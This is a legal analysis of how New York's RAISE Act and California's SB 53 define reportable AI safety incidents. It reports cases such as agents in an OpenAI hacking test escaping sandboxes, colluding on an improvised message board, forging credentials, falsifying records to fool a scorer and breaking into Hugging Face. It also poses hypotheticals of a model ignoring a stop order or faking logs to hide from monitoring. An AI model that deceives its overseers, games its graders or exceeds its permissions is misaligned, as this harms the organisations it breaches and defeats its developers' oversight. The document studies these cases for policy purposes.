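DIGIT is new and small. Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, though other Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state budgeted $10.4 million for the staff and computer systems needed to carry out the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. Phillips-Robins and Singer question whether New York and California have the capacity to enforce their laws, and note that neither law provides a framework for analysing incidents. If an office like this received hundreds of reports about banned users and broken filters, it might overlook an important one, as Clark feared.

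The June 2025 text would probably not have produced that many reports, because the evidence test excluded nearly all trivial events. Hochul and the legislature created the small office in the same settlement that narrowed the definition, so its size was not a problem with the June 2025 text. The attorney general has since announced a unit dedicated to enforcing AI laws, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT may also grow because, as Morrison Foerster explained, large developers must pay fees towards the programme's running costs.

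The amended definition doesn't put the gravest events first either, because it depends mostly on whether someone has already been hurt, not on how much harm could follow. A developer must report that a model ignored a stop command and burned one technician's hand, but not that criminals have copied a model that could help them make a biological weapon. Anyone can now report a suspected incident to DIGIT, so the public may send it more trivial reports than a handful of developers would have.

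If lawmakers were worried about overloading officials, they could have set reporting deadlines by urgency, such as 72 hours for injuries and stolen weights, and a monthly list for failed controls and unauthorized use. Officials would then have read the urgent reports first and checked the lists for patterns when they had time.

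## Both definitions applied to the same events

New York's duty to report does not begin until 1 January 2027, and no New York court has interpreted either definition, so the results below are readings of the two texts. California has used the amended wording since January 2026, and its officials had to interpret it that summer, when AI agents being tested broke into other companies' computers.

### Four invented cases

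Suppose that in each case the developer falls under both texts, sells its models in New York, and learns all the facts at once.

**Stolen weights.** An employee copies a model's complete weights and sells them to a criminal group, which has not yet hurt anyone. Under the June 2025 text, this is a theft, and the sale to criminals is good evidence of increased risk. The developer would have a better argument against reporting if the buyer were a rival company that wanted to study the model. Under the amended text, the developer has nothing to report. The employee's permission to open the files doesn't matter under either text, because he had no permission to take them.

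**Loss of control.** An AI agent running the forklifts in a warehouse keeps loading after a supervisor orders it to stop, and a forklift breaks a worker's leg. The amended text probably requires a report. Under the June 2025 text, a broken leg is not enough, and the developer would have to find out why the agent kept going. If a network fault had lost the order, the accident would not be evidence about the risk of a hundred deaths, and it might be only a malfunction rather than a loss of control. If the agent had received the order and worked around it to meet a deadline, the accident would be much better evidence of that risk, because the same model might resist a stop order when more lives were at risk.

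If a man with an ordinary account used a model's advice to make a chemical weapon and killed 60 people in a theatre, the attack would pass the amended threshold of more than 50, provided the model gave him expert-level help he couldn't have found in public sources. Sixty deaths fall short of the old threshold of 100, but that threshold also counted serious injuries, and such an attack would probably seriously injure at least 40 more people. Even if it didn't, a developer whose terms of use forbid weapons work could call this an unauthorized use of the model, and it could hardly deny that the attack was evidence of a risk of 100 casualties.

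**A false log.** A developer's engineers use an unreleased model to maintain the company's software. The model opens a server they told it to avoid, then writes a false log entry to hide this from the company's monitoring. Nobody had set this up as a test. The deception clause of the amended text fits the event closely, and the main doubt is whether the event demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. That may depend on the server. The case would be weak if the server held the staff holiday calendar, but strong if it controlled the model's own training. Under the June 2025 text, the event is behaviour that no user requested, and a small increase in risk could be enough. That text could have covered the event even if the model had left an honest log.

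| Event | June 2025 text | Amended text | Deciding words | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals buy stolen weights; nobody is hurt | Probably reportable | Not reportable | "Demonstrable evidence"; "results in death or bodily injury" | How much the buyers' intentions matter under the June 2025 text |
| An agent ignores a stop order and breaks a worker's leg | Reportable only if the cause points to a wider danger | Probably reportable | "Increased risk of critical harm"; "loss of control" | Whether the agent resisted the order or never received it |
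| A chemical attack kills 60 people | Probably reportable | Probably reportable | "One hundred or more people"; "more than fifty people" | How many others were seriously injured, and how expert the model's help was |
| A model falsifies a log to hide from its developer's monitoring | Probably reportable | Probably reportable | "Other than at the request of a user"; "deceptive techniques" | Whether the event shows a large enough increase in risk |

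### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. It had confined the agents to sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, but they escaped. According to OpenAI's technical report, they reached the public internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They gained administrator-level control of some of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in a version with more safeguards, also took part.

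OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they improvised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

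Under the June 2025 text, the attack fits at least two of the four kinds of incident. Nobody had asked the agents to break into Hugging Face, and METR found that they recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The sandbox also failed completely enough to count as a "critical failure" on any reading of that phrase.

The evidence test is harder to meet, because the agents were trying to get good marks in a test and nobody has shown that they came close to killing a hundred people or causing $1 billion in damages. But the June 2025 text required only evidence of some increase in risk, and one of its two routes to critical harm was crime by a model that no human was supervising. Hundreds of agents breaking into a company for days without their developer noticing is a smaller version of such a crime. OpenAI called the event the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting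 offensively without authorization" and warned that criminals would copy the method. After that, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it was not evidence of increased risk. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that Bores, who sponsored the June 2025 text, joined lawmakers from California and Illinois in calling the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all".

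The attack was therefore probably a safety incident under the June 2025 text. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 23 July. It made the link public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an unidentified AI agent. A short statement to two state agencies by the deadline would have added very little.

### Would New York have heard before the attack?

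The old definition could have made more difference to the events that led up to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs, and the company's own report gives their dates. The last column of this table adds 72 hours to each date, assuming the event was a safety incident.

| When OpenAI learned of it | What its staff found | Report due under the June 2025 text |
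|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was exchanging notes with other agents and using the internet without permission | About 29 May |
| 27 June | Agents in the ExploitGym test were using an internal server as a message board and as a way into the network | About 30 June |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of that server | 8 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI's agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 23 July |

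The evidence in May was weak. Agents had started looking for ways around their restrictions earlier that month because some of their tasks depended on files they couldn't reach, and breaking a rule to fetch a missing file does little to show a risk of mass casualties. In June, the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test.

The discovery on 5 July was much more serious. Agents had taken over a server that nobody had told them to attack, and had kept access for more than a week. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. If the takeover was a safety incident, the report was due on 8 July. The agents found another way onto the internet that same day, and broke into Hugging Face three days later.

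Whether this was a safety incident under the June 2025 text is a close question. OpenAI could have argued that the agents had done no damage outside the company and that it had fixed the flaw they used. It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Their lack of understanding would be a poor defense, since the law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, and the June 2025 text required only facts that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

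A report on 8 July would probably not have protected Hugging Face. The two agencies had no duty to act on it, and three days is very little time for officials to understand a problem that OpenAI's own staff had misjudged. The reporting duty might have helped inside OpenAI, because someone would have had to decide within 72 hours whether the takeover was evidence of a larger danger. That person might have asked what the agents had been writing to each other. Because no one was injured, the amended text would have required that decision only if the deception clause might apply.

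### Does the deception clause cover the attack?

There are no reports that the attack killed or injured anyone, so the amended clauses on stolen weights and loss of control do not apply. On the wider reading of "materialization", the harm to Hugging Face might count if the agents had created a material risk of losses above $1 billion, but this would be difficult to prove. The remaining clause to consider is the one on deception.

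The most detailed legal analysis is Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. They considered the laws of California, New York and Illinois together, because all three define a critical safety incident the same way, and found it "far from clear" that the attack qualified. They thought the attack might meet each condition of the deception clause, but doubted that it met all of them.

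#### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The usual explanation for the attack on Hugging Face was that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gave the same motive in its background paper for a 10 August hearing. A model that steals answers has cheated, but it may not have deceived anyone about its own conduct.

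A month later, METR reported that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had found an illegitimate way to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify them. So they looked for ways to falsify the records, and eventually found one that made a record show a different command from the one an agent had run. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 records it examined. All the alterations it saw were small trials, though it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

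This makes the case for deception much stronger than it was in July. The agents had falsified their developer's records of their own behaviour. But the clause also requires that a model use deception "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of its developer, which suggests a purpose. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated purpose was to trick the scorer, not people. They also did not try to disguise their written reasoning, which OpenAI's staff could read. A scorer is not obviously "monitoring" in the sense of watching for danger. A court might still decide that it was, because the developer uses the scorer to find out what its model did, and anyone investigating the attack had to rely on the same records.

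OpenAI's report contains another possible deception that Arnold and Llerena could not have known about. The agents forged credentials that the company's own server accepted, and used them to gain administrator rights. Getting past the server's restrictions certainly subverted a control. OpenAI could reply that only a person can be deceived, and that fooling a computer's identity check is just a break-in. This objection has some merit, because if every forged credential counted, a large share of all hacking by models would be deception and the word would exclude very little.

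#### Whether a hacking test is "designed to elicit this behavior"

Commentators disagreed about the exclusion for tests. KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that California's law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. In their view, the test was meant to draw out hacking skills against assigned targets in a controlled environment, and they knew of nothing to suggest that OpenAI had designed it to see whether agents would deceive the company or attack a real business.

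Arnold and Llerena have the better reading. "This behavior" refers to the deception the clause has just described, and OpenAI designed ExploitGym to measure something else. If any safety test were enough, the drafters could have stopped at "evaluation". OpenAI's best counterargument is that a hacking test encourages a model to trick computer systems, so some trickery against the wrong system is predictable. But even if that result is predictable, the test was not designed to elicit it.

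KQED's report also describes an event that is much harder to classify. In April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a closed system and contacted a researcher, who had dared it to try. It then found a route to the wider internet without being asked. The exclusion would cover any deception the model used to escape, because the researcher had asked it to escape. It is much less clear that the exclusion would cover any deception it used to reach the wider internet.

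#### Whether the attack demonstrated a materially increased risk

Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was the hardest to satisfy. The attack had injured nobody and cost little, so it fell far short of the mass casualties or enormous losses in the definition of catastrophic risk. They added that better hacking skills do make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI.

That last point is less convincing than the first. A model that scores higher in a hacking test has shown more skill, but these agents used theirs on a real company against their developer's wishes. They also did two of the three things that can create a catastrophic risk, by carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision and evading their developer's control. It is unclear whether similar conduct could plausibly kill more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in a single incident.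 OpenAI's description of the attack as a "critical shift in the security landscape" supports the argument that it could, but security teams often write about threats in such terms, and a court would want to know how the damage could become so large.

The result under the amended definition is uncertain. After the August reports, a careful developer would probably have filed a report rather than rely on winning all these arguments, but a court could reasonably have found that it didn't have to. Under the June 2025 text, the same facts were enough for a safety incident even without deception, and the increase in risk did not have to be material.

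### The link to New York

Both texts also apply only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, in the wording of the New York State Senate's print of the amending bill. GPT-5.6 Sol probably qualifies if customers in New York can buy it. The version that attacked Hugging Face had fewer safeguards than the one on sale, but OpenAI would struggle to argue that switching off some filters had created a different model.

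It is harder to show that the law covers the research model, because OpenAI never released it and only a few of its staff used it. Someone would have to show that the staff had developed or run it partly in New York. It might be enough that an agent had run commands on a server in the state, if that counts as the model "operating" there, but this is unclear in both texts. Since the research model did most of the damage, the state might have had a clear right to hear only about GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part.

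The threshold of 10^26 operations is probably easier to apply. OpenAI says the research model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so if one is a frontier model, the other probably is too.

### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organizations during tests. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at the company, described the events at a California hearing on 10 August, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise and used "very basic techniques" to get into them. Guru said that no customer data was affected, that Anthropic had stopped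 the tests and told the organizations, and that an outside group was reviewing the events.

These breaches are harder to classify under the June 2025 text than the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had asked its models to break into computers, but they broke into the wrong ones. Anthropic could argue that the models were trying to carry out a user's request, so they had not behaved "other than at the request of a user". The clause on failed controls fits better, because a test environment that should have been closed was open to the internet, and the models breached someone else's systems as a result.

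The models' mistaken belief also affects the evidence test. Under the June 2025 text, the question was whether a model's conduct would have been a crime if a human had done it. A security tester who breaks into a real company believing it is a practice target usually doesn't intend to commit a crime. He might still be reckless if he ignored obvious signs that the target was real, and recklessness could be enough for some offences. So a lawyer deciding whether the breaches were a small version of critical harm would need to know what the models had seen and how they had interpreted it. The case for a report would be strong if they had noticed real customer names and carried on. But if the systems looked just like the practice ones, the breaches would mainly be evidence of careless test setup.

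Even a careless setup can be evidence of increased risk if the same mistake could do much more damage with a more capable model. The June 2025 text probably required a report, but Anthropic would have had a reasonable argument that it didn't.

The answer is clearer under the amended text. On Anthropic's account, the breaches were not critical safety incidents, because there is no sign that anybody was injured, and a model that thinks it is doing its assigned exercise is not deceiving its developer.

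The review also gives some idea of how many reports a broader definition might produce. Three cases in 141,000 logs is about one in 47,000. This rate is low, although Anthropic was looking for one type of event and would have found more if it had searched for everything the June 2025 text covered. Neither text would have required the review, which Anthropic did because another company had published a warning. This suggests that developers can learn from each other's near misses, much as pilots do.

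### An agent in an Australian health portal

In June an OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Under the June 2025 text, the result would depend on what someone had asked the agent to do. If a patient had given it his password and told it to download a receipt, it would have been doing what he asked. If it had got in without anyone's permission, it would have acted autonomously, and the developer would have to consider whether this was evidence of something much worse. Unrequested access to one portal is fairly weak evidence of that unless the agent had defeated serious security.

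Neither definition deals well with harm to privacy. An agent could read the medical records of a million people without killing or injuring any of them. The June 2025 text counted only deaths, injuries and damage to "rights in money or property", so the breach would matter only as evidence of one of those harms. Under the amended text, it would be an incident only if the agent had also deceived its developer, not just the Australian government.

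The portal's location in Australia would not rule out a report in New York under either text, because the required link to New York depends on where the model is developed, deployed or operating, not where its effects occur. If New Yorkers could use the same model, OpenAI might have had to report the Australian incident.

### California's first months with the same words

California officials have applied the shared wording to the attack on Hugging Face and decided it did not qualify. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

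Snow's view deserves some weight because his office receives the reports, but it isn't conclusive. He gave his view 16 days before OpenAI and METR published what they knew about forged credentials and falsified records, and neither he nor the spokesperson mentioned the deception clause in their quoted remarks. California's attorney general, who can sue over a missing report, has opened an investigation of the attack and could disagree with Snow.

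Journalists have mostly treated the question as settled. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside California's disclosure rules. Mission Local wrote, without attributing this to an official, that SB 53 also didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. KQED described the law as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, a description that omits deception.

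OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly whether it thought it had to report the attack. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says that in August the company asked the state to extend the law to require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for serious incidents. This suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI thought the existing law did not cover the attack. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but talking to the police does not count as reporting under SB 53.

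No report to Cal OES about any of these events has become public. This is only weak evidence that nobody filed one, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He had a reason to say this, since he was running for Congress on his AI record, but the bill's text gives his claim some support. SB 1047 had the four kinds of incident that New York borrowed, and its list of critical harms, unlike New York's, included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But it also required an incident to increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have argued that it had reduced the risk by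 discovering the agents' misbehaviour and shutting them down.

Arnold and Llerena conclude from the episode that a developer often cannot tell whether its model used deception, or whether an event points to a larger danger, until someone has investigated. They argue that a law should not make those findings a condition of reporting, since a report is supposed to start the investigation. This criticism also applies to the June 2025 text, though less strongly, because its evidence test would have required an early judgement about risk but not a finding that the model had deceived anyone.

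*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and says California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In the Hugging Face case, nearly all the public evidence came from disclosures that the companies chose to make. OpenAI invited METR's investigators to see the agents' records, but it set the dates they could examine, could redact private information, and kept the adequacy of its own safeguards out of scope.

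Cal OES will publish its first total in 2027. If that total is zero, readers will not be able to tell whether no event met the definition or a developer failed to report one that did.

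## Whether other reports and new rules can fill the gap

One could argue that New York will still hear about near misses in other ways, even though the amended definition leaves most of them out. Gounardes and Bores didn't make quite this argument, but they claimed that the law went beyond SB 53. Their announcement of the signing, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, listed "key additional protections", including an office that could issue rules and publish a yearly report on AI safety. It also listed the 72-hour deadline, but that applies only to events that meet the definition, so it doesn't help with the near misses left out.

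On 5 July 2026, six days before agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI staff learned that the agents had taken over an internal server. This discovery is a good test case. The table is based on the assumption that the amended Act was already in force and that the deception clause did not apply.

| Means | Would it have revealed the takeover? | How soon | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly summary | Only if OpenAI had chosen to mention it | By 30 October | DIGIT |
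| Report from the public | Only if an employee had come forward | At any time | DIGIT, which could have ignored it |
| New rule on near misses | Yes, if the rule covered such events and survived in court | By the rule's own deadline | DIGIT |
| Annual report | At most in general terms | The next annual report | The governor and legislative leaders |
| Federal standard | Only if it covered near misses and OpenAI had opted into it | At the same time as the federal report | A federal agency and DIGIT |

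### Quarterly summaries

Large frontier developers must send DIGIT a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from the internal use of their models, such as having a model write the company's own software. California requires these summaries too. New York's are due every three months, unless DIGIT agrees to another reasonable schedule that the developer requests. According to National Law Review, the department's guidance makes them due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so the summaries for the law's first quarter are due by 30 April 2027.

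Of the reports the Act already requires, this one is the most likely to reveal a near miss, because it covers models the public never sees and doesn't depend on an injury. Each large developer must also describe in its safety framework how it manages the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did.

But the developer only has to summarize its assessments, so it could conclude that its safeguards were adequate without mentioning that agents had got past one of them in August. The Act doesn't specify what a summary must contain or how often a developer must carry out an assessment. Leaving out a serious breach might still be illegal, because the Act prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could defend itself by showing that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

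The summaries would also come too late for an emergency. OpenAI's warnings of May and June 2026 would have belonged in a summary due on 30 July, more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

Some near misses would not belong in the summaries because they are not risks of internal use. Examples include a criminal stealing model weights from a server and a banned customer returning under a false name.

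### Published frameworks and transparency reports

A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It can put them in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and testing that developers often publish anyway. System cards sometimes describe alarming behaviour in tests, so the public may learn of some near misses this way. But the duty applies only once a model is released, so it would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model. A developer may also redact details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, but it must explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

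The framework could do more, because the attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer breaks its own. A promise in the framework to tell DIGIT about any theft of weights within three days, for example, would be enforceable. But this duty would bind only developers that chose to make the promise, and they could later withdraw it by publishing the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

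### Reports from employees and the public

According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), DIGIT invites the public on its official page to report suspected incidents. This helps people who have seen something worrying but can't prove that it caused an injury. Under the Act, though, the reporting form must include the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and most near misses don't qualify. People can still report them, but DIGIT doesn't have to review those reports.

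Victims may be the quickest to report. Hugging Face could have written to DIGIT when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. But the attack was already over, and Hugging Face could not have told DIGIT whose agents they were.

DIGIT would have needed a report from someone inside OpenAI to learn of the takeover on 5 July. The Act doesn't protect employees who report dangers. New York's general whistleblower law may protect some of them, since it covers disclosures of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But an engineer would have to be fairly sure that a server takeover was such a danger before risking her job, and many of OpenAI's engineers work in California.

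### Could a rule require near-miss reports?

Section 1429 of the amended text authorizes DIGIT to adopt rules that implement the Act "as needed". It also lets DIGIT "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency, giving as examples "post-critical safety incident information", "sharing plans and protocols", and sending safety frameworks to the office.

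DIGIT can't rewrite the definition of a critical safety incident, because only the legislature can amend a statute. It could try to create a separate report for near misses, with its own name and deadline. Whether it has the power to do so is a close question.

The wording gives DIGIT a good case that it can require near-miss reports. "Additional" reporting must mean something the Act doesn't already require, and the New York State Senate's print introduces the examples with "including but not limited to". It would also be strange for the legislature to let an office consider requirements it could never impose. A near-miss rule would fit the Act's stated purpose of informing the government about "emerging risks".

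A developer challenging the rule would point out that the legislature wrote "consider" here but "adopt" in the sentence before. It would add that the three examples are modest, and that courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the examples given with it. It would also argue that the legislature passed and then repealed a requirement to report near misses, so DIGIT would be restoring by regulation what the sponsors had given up in a bargain.

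New York's highest court took a similar argument seriously in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). A state health council had restricted indoor smoking after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on a law. The court struck down the restrictions, partly because the council had made policy choices that belonged to elected lawmakers. But the council relied on a very general power to protect public health, whereas section 1429 specifically mentions additional reporting.

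A rule limited to a few clear events, such as the theft of a complete set of weights, would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge. A rule that restored all four of the old kinds of incident, along with the evidence test, would be much easier to challenge.

DIGIT could take less legal risk by specifying what the quarterly summaries must contain, such as a list of every occasion in the quarter when a model got past the developer's oversight. The Act already requires the summaries, so DIGIT would mostly be filling in details. Requiring that list would have revealed the 5 July takeover, though perhaps not until 30 October, because the Act itself sets the three-month schedule.

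DIGIT could also issue a rule interpreting the Act's unclear terms. If it adopted the wider reading of "materialization", for example, developers would have to report a failed chemical attack that killed two people. A court would not have to accept DIGIT's interpretation, but most developers would probably follow it to avoid a dispute.

"Post-critical safety incident information" sounds less useful because it is available only after an event has met the definition. DIGIT could still learn of earlier near misses by requiring developers that report an injury to list the warnings they received in the preceding months. These reports would come too late to help the person who was hurt, but DIGIT might learn what to look for at other companies.

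It's uncertain whether the attorney general could fine a developer for breaking a near-miss rule. She can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to transmit a document required "under this article", which probably includes documents required by rules made under the article. The separate penalty for not reporting an incident applies only to reports that section 1422 requires.

In their accounts of DIGIT's preparations, Infobae and National Law Review describe its guidance and website but mention no proposed rule. New York agencies normally must publish a proposal and accept comments for 60 days, so a near-miss rule is unlikely to be in force when the Act takes effect.

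### Who can read the reports

A company has a reason to hesitate before voluntarily warning the state about a near miss, because its report might become public. The Act exempts "a report of a critical safety incident" from New York's public records law, but that arguably doesn't cover a report of an event outside the definition. The company might have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. DIGIT could not promise confidentiality in a rule, because only a statute can create a new exemption. The Act does exempt any report that DIGIT passes to another government body, but a company can't count on DIGIT to pass its report on.

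The exemption for quarterly summaries appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports of internal-use assessments under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably correct this, because section 1422 also requires DIGIT to set up a confidential way to submit the summaries and to limit which staff can read them.

DIGIT may share incident reports and summaries with other government bodies, taking into account how severe an incident was and whether the danger continues. It could therefore warn federal investigators or California. The Act does not mention sharing the reports with other developers, who may be best able to use them. Apart from the annual report, New York has nothing like NASA's warnings to the aviation industry.

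Another possible reader is the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which Hochul opened at Binghamton University in November 2026. The state expects its researchers to test AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. Greg Morrisett, a co-chair, told CBS News (*Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*) that one problem the researchers could work on was keeping agents from escaping their sandboxes. The researchers would learn a lot from reports of actual escapes.

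However, Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reported that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. This restriction may be a choice rather than a legal limit. Binghamton is part of the state university, so DIGIT could argue that the center is a government body it is allowed to share reports with.

### Federal reports in place of New York's

The Act lets DIGIT accept a federal reporting standard instead of New York's, provided that the standard is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" New York's and is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The standard can be a law, regulation or guidance document. A developer that wants to use it must declare this to DIGIT. If the developer then fails to meet the standard, it breaks New York's law, even if the federal document is only guidance. If the standard later becomes too weak, DIGIT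 must withdraw its approval.

The provision could bring reports of near misses to New York, though the drafters may not have planned this. A developer that opts in must send DIGIT a copy of each incident report the federal standard requires, at the same time as it sends the original. If the federal definition were wider than New York's, some of those reports would be about events that had hurt nobody.

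A commentary on the House bill, *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, describes a definition of this sort. Under the FRONTIER Act, any of four triggers would make an event a critical safety incident, and three of them require no harm. The bill's deadline is 72 hours, so DIGIT could probably approve it. An earlier federal proposal allowed 15 days, which would be hard to call equivalent.

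But a developer would have little reason to opt in. It would have to file the federal reports either way, and by staying with New York's own system it could avoid sending DIGIT the ones about near misses. New York would receive those reports only from companies that cared more about following a single procedure than about keeping near misses private. Developers would no longer face this choice if Congress preempted New York's reporting duty.

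### What the state has done so far

DIGIT opened the RAISE Portal, its website for registration and reports, on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register there by 1 January 2027. According to Infobae, DIGIT explains on its official page that an urgent 24-hour warning to the police or another authority does not replace the 72-hour report to the state. Neither Infobae nor National Law Review describes any guidance on the disputed parts of the definition, such as what counts as a loss of control.

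Registration will give DIGIT an informal way to ask about near misses. Each large developer must name three contacts to receive the state's questions about the Act. If officials read in the news that a company had lost a model's weights, they could call and ask what happened. The Act gives DIGIT no express power to demand an answer, but a developer that answered could not lawfully make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. DIGIT could ask only about events it had already heard about.

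Attorney General Letitia James announced her AI enforcement unit on 17 November, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Even without a critical safety incident, the unit could investigate whether a developer misled the state in a quarterly summary or broke its own framework. Its lawyers might find near misses that way, but they would first need some reason to suspect the company.

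In September Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. DIGIT would probably need a new law to require these, because the additional requirements mentioned in section 1429 concern only reporting and publication.

### The annual report and the "RAISE Act 2.0"

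From January 2028, DIGIT must report yearly to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house, and senior members of two legislative committees. The report must include anonymized totals for the critical safety incidents DIGIT has reviewed, and it may include anything else DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. DIGIT could therefore describe a near miss in general terms if it had learned of one. Because there are so few developers, it might struggle to give useful details without revealing which company was involved.

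The report may also recommend changes to the Act, including a wider definition. But DIGIT will have little evidence for such a change, because it will mostly see events that meet the current definition. Several years without a reportable incident could mean that the models were safe or that the definition was too narrow. Even a recommendation in DIGIT's first report would not reach the legislature until a year after the Act took effect.

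Gounardes has already proposed legislation without waiting for a recommendation. S10456, which he introduced in May 2026, would make DIGIT set minimum standards for safety frameworks, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). Such standards could require developers to record near misses and report them to the state. The bill went to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee.

At the end of October he and Assemblymember Jordan Wright proposed a much larger bill, S10731, known as the RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would apply to frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, and would give them 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research.

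The press accounts describe this as a new duty and don't mention a change to the definition of a critical safety incident. If the bill leaves the definition unchanged, New York could receive more warnings while keeping the wording it shares with California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315.

The proposed duty resembles the old evidence test, but it may be easier to apply. The June 2025 text set no baseline for an "increased" risk. The new bill would require risk assessments every 90 days, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*, so a developer could compare new information with an assessment no more than three months old. It's less clear whether the duty would cover stolen weights, since a theft makes a model more dangerous to the public without changing the model.

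The bill would also have the state license independent examiners to check companies' safety practices. They might find near misses that a developer had overlooked or preferred not to report. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only a few days. An examiner with a legal right to see the records would be much better able to investigate.

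Companies would have strong reasons to comply. The maximum fines would be $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million, as PYMNTS calculated in *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. DIGIT could also limit the computing power a developer uses for training, which the industry is likely to oppose much more strongly than another reporting form.

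BKReader reported that the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee on 2 November. It belongs to the 2025–2026 session, so if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of December, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. The bill would also need Hochul's signature. CBS News reported that she plans to look for more ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws in the coming months. But in December 2025 she signed the first RAISE Act only after the sponsors had agreed to replace it.
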